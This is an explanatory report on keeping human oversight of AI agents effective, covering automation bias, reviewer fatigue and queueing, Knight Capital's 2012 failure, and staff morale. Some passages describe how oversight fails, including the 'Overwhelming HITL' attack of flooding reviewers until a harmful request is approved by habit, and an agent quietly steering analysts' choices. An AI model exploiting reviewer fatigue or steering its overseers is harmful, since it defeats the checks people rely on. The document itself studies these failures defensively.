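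Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the panel in front of them showed the correct reading.

The two kinds of error need different precautions in an accounts department. A clerk may pass a forged invoice unexamined because the agent raised no concern, or may accept a supplier's new account number because the agent recommended it, ignoring the fact that the supplier has always banked in Leeds. A company might prevent the second error by removing recommendations from the screen, but staff would still feel reassured when a usually reliable agent raised no concern.

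Fatigue is not needed to explain Skitka and her colleagues' result. The students with the aid had all the information the other students had, and more, but did worse because they had stopped looking at the gauges.

### Cognitive surrender and other experiments with language models

A language model gives reasons, usually in good prose, which may make it harder to disagree with than a cockpit aid that only signals "respond" or stays silent. In February 2026 two academics at the Wharton business school, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for what can follow. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes the definition, in which a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". This goes further than delegation, because someone who delegates a sum to a calculator still knows that the calculator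 did it.

Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult an AI assistant whose accuracy they secretly controlled. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. People also grew more confident when they used it, including when it misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved performance but didn't remove the pattern.

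On these figures, using any assistant that is right more than three times in eight would raise the average score, and modern models do far better than that on most office work. Surrender may therefore be a good policy for someone who wants the highest average score, but it is a bad one for someone whose job is to catch the machine's errors, because when the machine was wrong, people did worse than they would have done without it.

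In July, an Italian group found a stronger effect using AI hints that were always wrong. Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered difficult questions and could always say they did not know. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the hints made people much less willing to admit ignorance. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped only slightly. But AI hints at work are rarely always wrong, and people answering questions outside their own field have little to check them against.

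In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether professionals who know their subject are better at resisting an agent's influence. The participants were 50 analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. Each used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand it. The work included four decisions that each had two reasonable answers, such as how to measure productivity. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that answer, and the analysts didn't know it had been assigned.

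Participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some had stated a preference before hearing the agent's case. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their decisions, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

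Other results in the trial were weaker. The agent also leaned one way on the final recommendation, which shifted the analysts' choices by an estimated 17 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Nor did the trial establish that the agent could get people to recommend a policy at odds with their own numbers (an estimated 23 points, p = 0.110). With only 50 participants, effects of that size could be real or noise. The agent may not have needed to influence the final recommendation directly. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme from the agent's leanings alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer.

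None of this is automation bias in the strict sense, because neither answer was wrong, and it is reasonable for an analyst to accept a good argument. Still, a company that asks for an expert's signature generally wants a second opinion, and the expert may only be repeating the agent's. The agent may also have reduced errors. Three of the 50 analysts who used an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without one. But those 11 had less experience on average, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the agent prevented errors.

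A trial at Microsoft points more clearly the other way. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared analysts who sorted suspicious emails with and without the company's agent. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. They also spent more time on the malicious emails and did not simply accept the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious. Microsoft sells the agent, so the results call for some caution, but the gains are large.

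The design of the work may account for much of the difference. The agent put the emails most likely to be attacks at the front of the queue, so analysts saw attacks more often and before they grew tired. These conditions were the reverse of those in Wolfe's rare-target experiment. Each email also had a right answer that an analyst could find by looking at it. However, the reassuring result about rubber-stamping concerns emails that the agent called malicious. An attack that the agent wrongly labels harmless would sit at the back of the queue, where an analyst is least likely to think about it.

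### Seeing the problem and carrying on

Some oversight fails because people notice an error but don't act on it. According to a figure Perez cites, pilots make the required go-around (abandoning the landing to try again) in only about 3% of unstable approaches. These pilots have training, good instruments, a written rule and full authority, and they can usually tell from the cockpit when an approach is too fast or too high.

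The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety body, investigated why pilots continue unstable approaches instead of going around. It found that many pilots thought the criteria for a stable approach were stricter than safety required, and that airline managers did little when crews ignored them. Pilots also draw the wrong lesson from experience, because most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, and each one they continue seems to confirm that going around would have wasted fuel.

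An accounts clerk would face similar temptations. Most invoices that look slightly odd turn out to be genuine. Querying one may immediately lose a discount and irritate the supplier, while the harm from letting it through is uncertain and may fall on someone else. Ten minutes before a payment run, a clerk may well notice the foreign account number, feel uneasy and still approve the payment.

People may also see the danger and expect the machine to deal with it. The Straits Times mentions a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Trent Victor and colleagues published the details in 2018. Participants drove for half an hour on a test track while the car steered and braked reliably. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, and the automation did nothing. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed with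 their eyes on the object. The researchers had told drivers about the car's limitations, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

That result weakens the case for any policy that relies on proof that staff are watching. A company could track the clerk's eyes and require a click every ten minutes, and the clerk could comply fully but still fail to stop the £18,000 from going abroad.

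### Rotation, active tasks and forced predictions

Rotation is the oldest remedy, and there is good evidence that it works against plain inattention. Mackworth found that observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. In the invoice company, two clerks could swap between approvals and other work. Half an hour may be too long for a busy gate, though, because it would contain about 50 requests, and Anthropic's testers already had approval fatigue by that point. Rotation also reduces the clerks' understanding of the work, because a clerk who takes over at half past ten, though rested, hasn't seen what happened at ten.

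Adding a second observer may not help. Skitka and her colleagues found that pairs in their simulator made about as many automation-bias errors as people working alone. If both people trust the aid, the second adds little. Each may also assume that the other is checking.

Active tasks keep people in touch with the process if the tasks require thought. Bainbridge was sceptical of the old practice of making operators write down instrument readings, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Staff can likewise tick a box marked "I have reviewed this payment" without checking the payment properly. Giving people part of the real job works better. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy found that people who briefly took back manual control of an automated task were better at spotting automation failures once the task was automated again. Airlines encourage pilots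 to fly by hand now and then, mainly to prevent skill loss, but it may also help their attention.

The invoice company could have each clerk process one batch a day without the agents, from opening the invoices to preparing the payments. This would be slower, but the clerks would see ordinary invoices again and have some idea of what the agents should be doing with the rest.

Forced predictions, which require a person to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, are meant to reduce automation bias. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other ways of slowing people down, such as a delay before the AI's answer appeared. Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutes for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Compared with showing people the AI's answer and an explanation, the designs that forced them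 to think reduced their reliance on wrong advice but didn't eliminate it. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most, and people who enjoy mental effort got most of the benefit.

In the trial with the 50 analysts, those who had already taken a side still abandoned it in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other. A clerk who keeps a prediction in their head, or who can quietly revise it, may also abandon it after reading the agent's reply.

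A better version would save the clerk's first answer. For a change of bank details, the harness would show the clerk the invoice and the supplier's history and ask them to approve the change, refuse it or telephone the supplier. It would show the agent's recommendation only after the clerk had answered. If the two differed, the request would go to a colleague, even if the clerk now agreed with the agent. The colleague would also have to decide without seeing the agent's recommendation, because they might defer to it too. This arrangement would remove some of the reluctance to act, because the clerk wouldn't have to decide at ten to five whether an uneasy feeling justified holding up a payment. No experiment described here has tested it.

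## Speed and volume: when human review can keep up

A clerk who must give an answer before seeing the agent's answer will probably decide better, but will take longer over each request. At 100 payments and bank changes an hour, one extra minute per request adds 100 minutes of work every hour, which would occupy nearly two more people.

Human review can fall behind in two ways. An action may become irreversible before anyone can react, or requests may arrive faster than staff can handle them. Hiring more staff helps with the second problem but hardly at all with the first, because a payment that leaves in two seconds is gone before any clerk can review it, however many there are.

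### The time condition

Someone watching a running workflow can prevent harm only if they notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and halt the action before it becomes irreversible:

time to notice + understand + decide + halt < time until the action is irreversible

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies a similar condition when it judges whether a power plant can rely on staff to operate equipment by hand after a fire. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) defines the available time as running from the first cue that someone must act to the moment when harm follows if nobody does. In that time, staff must diagnose the problem and decide to act, then fetch equipment, walk to the right place, do the job and check that it worked. The final check is easy to forget in an office. A clerk who presses "stop" without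 checking may not learn until the next day that a payment went out anyway.

The time can also run out before the first cue appears. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* counts the delay before the cue separately, because it uses up part of the total window before operators can act. When the invoice company's £18,000 went abroad, the first sign of trouble was a call from Leeds the following day. Without an earlier warning, no clerk could have been quick enough to stop the payment.

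The NRC also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. If an operator finishes in time on one attempt out of three, the action is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. A company that tests its stop control once, on a quiet morning with its best clerk, has shown only that stopping is feasible.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies the same reasoning to industrial alarms in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, which advises setting them to sound early enough for operators to respond before the plant's condition gets worse. Where no warning could come early enough, a machine has to respond instead. An older NRC document describes engineers drafting criteria, based on operators' response times, for deciding which safety actions could be left to a person. The engineers acknowledged that they lacked adequate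 data on those times, and a company that has just installed agents will probably have no such data.

### A payment released at once and a payment held for 15 minutes

Suppose an alert appears whenever an agent pays an account that the supplier has never used before. The clerk takes eight minutes to handle it: three to notice the alert, three to compare the account with the supplier's history, one to decide, and one to halt the payment and check that it has stopped.

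If the harness releases the payment at once, the bank may accept it within seconds. The clerk is then almost eight minutes too late, and would still be almost four minutes too late working twice as fast. Training and better screens can't save that much time.

If the harness holds the payment for 15 minutes, the clerk has seven minutes to spare. The hold is long enough to examine the record, but a call to the supplier might take another ten minutes and bring the total to 18. The clerk can decide in a minute that a payment looks odd, but finding out whether it is genuine can take all afternoon, so the clerk should be able to extend the hold on suspicion alone and make the call afterwards.

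A 15-minute hold is feasible in this example but not reliable. If the clerk takes a half-hour lunch and nobody covers, every payment from the first 15 minutes will go out before the clerk returns.

A hard gate removes the shortage of time, since the only deadline left is the invoice's due date, which is usually days away. But somebody has to deal with every gated payment, and the company may not have enough people to do it.

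### How many reviewers 100 requests an hour need

If the 100 requests take an average of two minutes each, the department has 200 minutes of review to do every hour, enough to occupy 3.3 people. Three reviewers can clear only 90 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 10 every hour. By the end of an eight-hour day, about 80 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait nearly an hour.

Although four reviewers can clear 120 requests an hour, which looks like enough, requests will still queue because they arrive unevenly. Six may come in one minute and none in the next three, and reviewers can't use the idle minutes to get ahead.

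The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how long such queues become in the early twentieth century, when he needed to know how many operators a telephone exchange required. His formula rests on several assumptions:

- requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate;
- review times vary widely around their average, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution);
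- all requests join one queue, and the next free reviewer takes the one that has waited longest;
- reviewers take no breaks, and no request leaves the queue unanswered.

Let c be the number of reviewers and a the workload in people, here 100 ÷ 30 = 3.33, since one reviewer clears 30 requests an hour. The chance that a new request has to wait is B ÷ (S + B), where

B = (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

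The average wait, in hours, is the chance of waiting divided by the spare capacity, 30c − 100. For four reviewers, B is 30.9 and S is 16.1, so the chance of waiting is 0.66. The spare capacity is 20 an hour, so the average wait is about two minutes.

| Reviewers | Requests they can clear in an hour | Share of time busy | Chance that a request waits | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | All of it | Certain once a backlog forms | Keeps growing |
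| 4 | 120 | 83% | 66% | About 2 minutes |
| 5 | 150 | 67% | 33% | About 24 seconds |

An average wait of two minutes is harmless for an invoice due on Friday, but it matters if payments are held for only 15 minutes. The clerk in the earlier example needed five minutes after noticing the alert, so if a request queues for more than ten minutes, the payment will go out before the clerk can stop it. In the model, about 2% of requests wait that long with four reviewers, or roughly two an hour. With five reviewers, fewer than one in ten thousand do. A company that considers only the average wait may think the fifth reviewer is unnecessary.

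The assumptions do not fit agents perfectly. If fifty agents all open the morning's post at nine o'clock, their requests will arrive in a burst, and waits will be longer than the formula gives. But if every review took exactly two minutes, the average wait with four reviewers would fall to about one minute. Breaks matter more than either of these effects, because the backlog starts to grow when one of the four reviewers goes to lunch.

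If the company doubles its agents and the volume rises to 200 requests an hour, four reviewers fall behind by 80 requests an hour. To keep up without more people, they would have to cut the average review to less than 72 seconds. At exactly 72 seconds they would have no slack, so they could never clear the backlog left by a burst of requests.

Reviewers who can see a growing queue will tend to read less of each request, even if nobody orders them to speed up. A manager who watches only the length of the queue will conclude that the department is coping. Each reviewer would also see 50 requests an hour instead of 25. By the fiftieth prompt in Anthropic's study, testers were refusing only about one dangerous command in twenty.

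Industrial plants set a much lower limit. ABB's *A simple way to know if your alarm management system is doing its job well* gives a rule of thumb of six alarms an hour for each operator. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because an alarm interrupts other work and ought to require a response, which makes it more demanding than a routine payment. But a reviewer who had to properly investigate one in four of their 25 requests would already be at the plant operator's limit.

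### Code review at a company that tripled its output

Software companies have already reached these volumes. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

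By the last month, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025. Total volume had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The amount of code to read grew even more, because the median pull request went from 35 changed lines to 61.

The firm let some changes through without human review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Since the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no human reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as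 before. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable changes by the same author in the same month.

None of this had an obvious effect on quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change than to add a feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary. He and colleagues consider the results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

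The study covered one firm, which set no limit on its developers' spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard the gain in output as an upper bound. Reviewers at a company less enthusiastic about these tools would face less pressure. But the flat reversal rate is less reassuring for an accounts department, because most bad changes to a program are easier to reverse than a misdirected payment.

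Some companies have responded by asking more senior staff to review changes. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. The senior engineer may well spot more problems, but the rule sends a growing volume of work to the smallest group of people.

### What review costs

A company can hire more reviewers if it is willing to pay for them. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running cost of an agent that handles a customer service task at a bank. Tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for, make up another 20 to 25%.

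The estimate has begun to circulate as a research finding. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times from an executive at the database company MongoDB, says McKinsey "found" it. McKinsey's article gives no sample or method, names no bank, and says its observations come from the firm's experience so far. The estimate also leaves out fixed costs, such as servers and the data scientists who maintain the agent, and McKinsey notes that token costs matter more in tasks such as writing code.

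Oversight's share of the cost can vary widely, as a rough calculation for the invoice company shows. Suppose each of the 1,000 hourly actions requires the model to read 20,000 tokens and write 1,000, and four reviewers cost $30 an hour each. At the prices McKinsey quotes for July 2026, a leading model would cost about $130 an hour. The reviewers would cost $120, roughly half of the total. With the older lightweight model in the same comparison, tokens would cost about $5 an hour and oversight would be 96% of the total. McKinsey's range is therefore believable for one kind of agent but a poor basis for another company's budget.

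If the figure is roughly right, though, companies have a strong reason to cut review. On McKinsey's numbers, halving oversight would save at least 35% of the variable cost, more than the bank would save if its tokens were free. McKinsey advises companies to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need a person, and expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of agent runs in customer onboarding.

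The letter in The Business Times suggests measuring where human intervention catches a material problem, changes the proposed action or only adds delay. This is sensible, but it takes a long time when errors are rare. If one false change of bank details arrives each week, a clerk who catches half of them could still go a month without catching any. That month would give a manager almost no evidence for removing the checkpoint.

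### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms have the longest experience with software that acts faster than its supervisors. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, built up positions in 45 minutes that cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

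In the preceding days, Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused an old on-off setting, which on the missed server still activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second.

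Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the disabled function. Knight could have fixed the fault in that time, before losing any money. But it had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Knight had given that account a limit of $2 million but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The screen also lagged when volumes were high.

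Understanding the problem took longer than noticing it. The account held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. They looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when technical staff should disconnect a faulty system.

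Senior people were already watching, so more observers would probably have made little difference. An automatic stop at a preset limit probably would have helped, and Knight was capable of building one, since it already had automatic shutdowns for some of another group's trading strategies. Human review at a point when nobody was in a hurry probably would have helped too. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

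Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on market access. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear erroneous or duplicated. These controls must work before an order reaches the market, because after that it may execute before anyone can cancel it.

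Knight had no control that compared the orders entering its system with the orders leaving it. An accounts department can add a similar check by having the harness count approved invoices going in and payments coming out, and stop when there are more payments than invoices.

### Trading halts and kill functions

Regulators have also tried to slow whole markets down. American exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, except late in the day, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The 15-minute halts give people time to read the news, check their positions and withdraw orders they no longer want.

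Some automatic halts are too short for human review. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered sharply within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, after which its price steadied and began to recover. The pause seems to have worked by breaking a cycle in which programs reacted to one another's sales. A short automatic pause may therefore be worthwhile in an agent workflow even when nobody is available to review the work during it.

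Halts can also make things worse, depending on the exact threshold and how people act as it approaches. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt, which ended trading early on two days in its first week. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The authorities suspended the scheme within days.

Since January 2018, the European Union has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, which the rules call "kill functionality". Their monitoring systems must also produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The kill function can't undo completed trades, just as stopping an AI agent can't reverse a payment it has already made.

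### Ways to reduce the review load

A company that can't keep up, and doesn't want to hire, can reduce the load in several ways. Each gives up something different.

| Method | What the company gives up | Where it suits the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the process | Speed | Payments that are not due for days |
| Cap the size | Large genuine payments go out late, and small errors still get through | A limit on the total agents can pay in an hour |
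| Sample | Most individual errors | Low-value, reversible actions |
| Review in batches | Prompt decisions, and some attention to each case | Routine payments to established accounts |
| Let machines screen | Independence, if the screener shares the agent's weaknesses | A first check on every request |
| Decide the rules in advance | Judgement about cases that nobody foresaw | Routine actions with clear limits |

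Slowing the process is unpopular because speed is usually why the company bought the agents. In accounts, though, a short delay often does little harm. If the harness releases only 60 gated requests an hour and holds the rest, three reviewers have ample time, and approval at three instead of ten makes no difference to a supplier whose invoice is due on Friday. This fails if the agents make more requests over the whole day than the reviewers can clear.

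A limit for each supplier gives some protection against deliberate flooding. HackerNoon notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists "Overwhelming HITL" (human in the loop) among the threats to agents. An attacker sends many harmless requests until reviewers approve them by habit, then sends a harmful one.

A cap on payments limits the loss from an error even before anyone finds it. If agents can pay out no more than £20,000 an hour without fresh approval, and somebody is certain to notice a fault within two hours, the company can lose at most £40,000. But the cap must stop payments automatically, unlike Knight's $2 million limit. It should also apply to the total paid, not just to each payment, because otherwise a criminal could split one large false invoice into several small ones.

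Sampling gives staff time to examine a few cases properly. If they check a random tenth of the 100 requests, two people can spend 12 minutes on each. However, they have a 90% chance of missing a single false change of bank details, and if there were four, as in the Leeds incident, they would miss all of them about two times in three. A fault that affects many payments is much easier to find. With 22 faulty cases, staff would have a 90% chance of catching at least one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that an agent keeps making the same error, but a poor defence against an individual fraud.

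Batching payments interrupts staff less often but doesn't reduce the time needed to review them. If each of 40 payments needs two minutes of thought, the batch needs 80 minutes, and a clerk who finishes in 10 minutes has skipped most of the review.

The case for machine screening is stronger, since Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its testers did. An opinion article on Mondaq argues that people can no longer keep up with the most complex and consequential agents, so other machines must watch them and report in terms people can act on. The article warns that much of the technology for this monitoring is not ready. It advises most companies to start with simpler agents, which seems wise for any company relying on a monitor it has not yet tested.

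Evidence from scientific publishing suggests that adding machine reviewers brings diminishing returns. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that AI reviewers raised and humans did not, about 82% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two humans. A panel of three AI reviewers covered only 46% of the human panel's specific criticisms. Similarly, three copies of a classifier may all miss the same forged invoice.

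*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which scientists received AI reviews of papers. In a survey, 54% of respondents found the reviews useful, but 49% thought the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% disagreed. The survey measured opinions rather than counting missed errors, but its results support using AI as an additional reviewer.

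Setting rules in advance lets people make decisions when nobody is waiting for an answer. The finance director can spend a morning considering which payments agents may make alone, while a clerk with a queue has two minutes. But a rule can cover a case its author never imagined, as when "updates to supplier records" turned out to include bank accounts. Because the harness applies the rule every time, one mistake in it can affect hundreds of payments before anyone notices.

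These methods work better together. Suppose 60 of the 100 hourly requests are small payments to accounts the company has used for years. A rule could let those through, subject to a machine check, an hourly cap and a random sample afterwards. The other 40 would include every change of bank details. Three reviewers, one fewer than the company needed for 100 requests, could then spend an average of three minutes on each request instead of two. The average wait would be little more than a minute, and the reviewers would have a third of their time free to telephone suppliers.

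## What feeling replaced by agents does to staff

With rules, caps and samples in place, the invoice company needs three reviewers instead of four. The three who stay will probably wonder which of them is next, and they may also notice that their job is no longer the one they applied for. Both feelings matter to the people who have them. They may also affect whether a clerk bothers to query a foreign account number, although the evidence for that is much thinner.

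### Four experiences behind one phrase

When staff say they feel replaced by agents, they may mean any of four things, and surveys often mix them.

| Experience | Example in the accounts department | Theory that predicts harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing the job | Rumours that the company will halve its accounts staff | Job insecurity |
| Loss of the valued part of the work | Agents now write to suppliers the clerk has known for years | Professional identity |
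| Being reduced to checking | The clerk approves 25 requests an hour and never learns what came of them | Self-determination: competence and connection |
| Taking orders from an agent | An agent decides which invoice the clerk opens next, and by when | Self-determination: autonomy |

A person can have one of these experiences without the others. A clerk two years from retirement may not fear for her job but still be miserable because she no longer speaks to anyone in Leeds. A new colleague may enjoy working with the agents but expect to be unemployed by Christmas. Reassurance about jobs would help the new colleague but not the clerk near retirement.

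Research on job insecurity treats the threat of losing a job as harmful even if the loss never comes, because people can neither plan for it nor prevent it.

According to theories of professional identity, people partly define themselves by what they do well. A machine that does the same thing threatens that definition even if nobody loses their job. Nelson and Irwin (2014), in *Defining What We Do—All Over Again*, studied this threat among American librarians, who had thought of themselves as expert searchers. The librarians at first dismissed internet search as inferior, and only later described their work as guiding and teaching people who searched for themselves.

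Psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people need autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (being effective at something) and connection with others. Work that frustrates these needs should reduce motivation and well-being. The theory predicts harm from any boss, human or machine, that leaves no room for choice, but it doesn't predict that machines make worse bosses than people.

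### Fear of losing the job

*Smart Technology, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and Algorithms (STARA)* (Brougham and Haar, 2018) was an early attempt to measure how expecting to be replaced affects people. It surveyed 120 employees in New Zealand's service sector, with an average age of 32. Four questions measured "STARA awareness", or how far people thought such technology could replace them, and others covered their attitudes to work and their mood.

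People with higher awareness were less committed to their employer (a correlation of −0.29) and less satisfied with their careers (−0.32). They were also more inclined to leave (0.29), more cynical about their work (0.33) and more likely to say that their job made them feel depressed, gloomy or miserable (0.25). These correlations are modest, since 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. After accounting for factors such as hours worked and general job insecurity, Brougham and Haar found that awareness explained a further 4% of the variation in commitment and 13% in career satisfaction.

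All of these results are correlations from one questionnaire, which each person answered once. Fear of technology may make people cynical, or people who are already cynical may expect the worst of technology. The word "awareness" is a little misleading, because three of the four questions ask whether the person is "personally worried", and worried people are probably somewhat gloomier than others anyway. Few people were very worried, and the average score was 1.7 out of 5. One bartender, for example, explained that making drinks "is a fine art if you do it the right way".

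Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence about cause and effect. De Witte, Pienaar and De Cuyper (2016) reviewed 57 of them in *Review of 30 Years of Longitudinal Studies on the Association Between Job Insecurity and Health and Well-Being*. Job insecurity generally preceded poorer psychological well-being, with less support for the reverse. Because these studies cover job insecurity in general, including from closures and restructuring as well as machines, they make it likely that fear of being replaced by agents is harmful but can't show how harmful.

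What a company tells its staff about its plans may affect them as much as the plans themselves. Brougham and Haar cite a 1995 study of an organisation going through major change, in which Dekker and Schaufeli concluded that prolonged uncertainty did more damage than knowing one's job would be lost. A finance director who avoids discussing staffing to spare people's feelings may therefore make them feel worse.

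### How well the fear matches the employment data

Brougham and Haar began their paper with a forecast that technology could take a third of existing jobs by 2025. That year has passed without job losses on that scale.

Employment records give some people more reason to worry than others. In August 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated "Canaries", their Stanford study of American employment. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers as a whole. Such a gap can open without dismissals if companies hire fewer beginners.

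Other researchers have found much less. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either two years after chatbots arrived, and could rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing unusually fast by historical standards.

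These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an average across all ages can hide a fall among the youngest, who are a small share of the workforce. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the fall. Young people in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, also suffered when technology firms cut hiring after the pandemic, and researchers can compare similar workers but can't rerun the period without AI. The Danish records also end before most companies had agents, so they are little help in understanding a department where fifty agents process the invoices.

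Present evidence gives experienced accounts clerks fairly little reason to expect to lose their jobs soon, but graduates hoping to become clerks have more reason to worry. This roughly matches how people felt in New Zealand, where employees aged 30 or under scored 1.9 for awareness and those over 50 scored 1.2. But in a later study by Brougham, people with higher awareness had lower scores for technological redundancy, which suggests that employees may not be the best judges of whether technology can do their jobs.

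### Losing the part worth having

Companies often promise that agents will do the dull work and leave staff the interesting work. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tasks within AI's reach are the dull ones. The researchers asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all, on 33 questions about meaning. A language model then rated about 10,000 more tasks in the same way, and the researchers compared those that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up with those it probably could not.

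In their ratings, workers associated the tasks exposed to AI more strongly with creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks depended on relationships, emotional awareness and being physically present. For example, an art director's first layout is exposed, while counselling a student is not.

The differences are small, though. Ranjit and colleagues treated a gap of at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale as meaningful, and creativity no longer showed a meaningful gap when they used only the human ratings. Their measure of exposure comes from patents, so it indicates what AI might do, not what any employer has handed over to it. The pattern also varies by occupation, with exposed tasks in office support scoring much lower on creativity, happiness and freedom than those in the arts or engineering.

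Few clerks would miss matching invoices to orders, but they might miss phoning suppliers. Ranjit and colleagues' results would put those calls among the tasks safer from automation, yet the invoice company has also given supplier queries to its agents. A company can give the sociable part of a job to a machine even if the machine does it rather badly.

An experiment suggests that the loss can carry over into work people still do themselves. In *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues had about 3,500 people complete short office tasks online, such as drafting an email, with or without a chatbot. Everyone then did a different task alone. Those who had just used the chatbot reported around 11% less intrinsic motivation and 20% more boredom on the second task. Because the researchers decided who got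 the chatbot, the result is more than a correlation. But the tasks took only minutes, the participants had no career at stake, and a chatbot that drafts an email does far less than an agent that runs a department.

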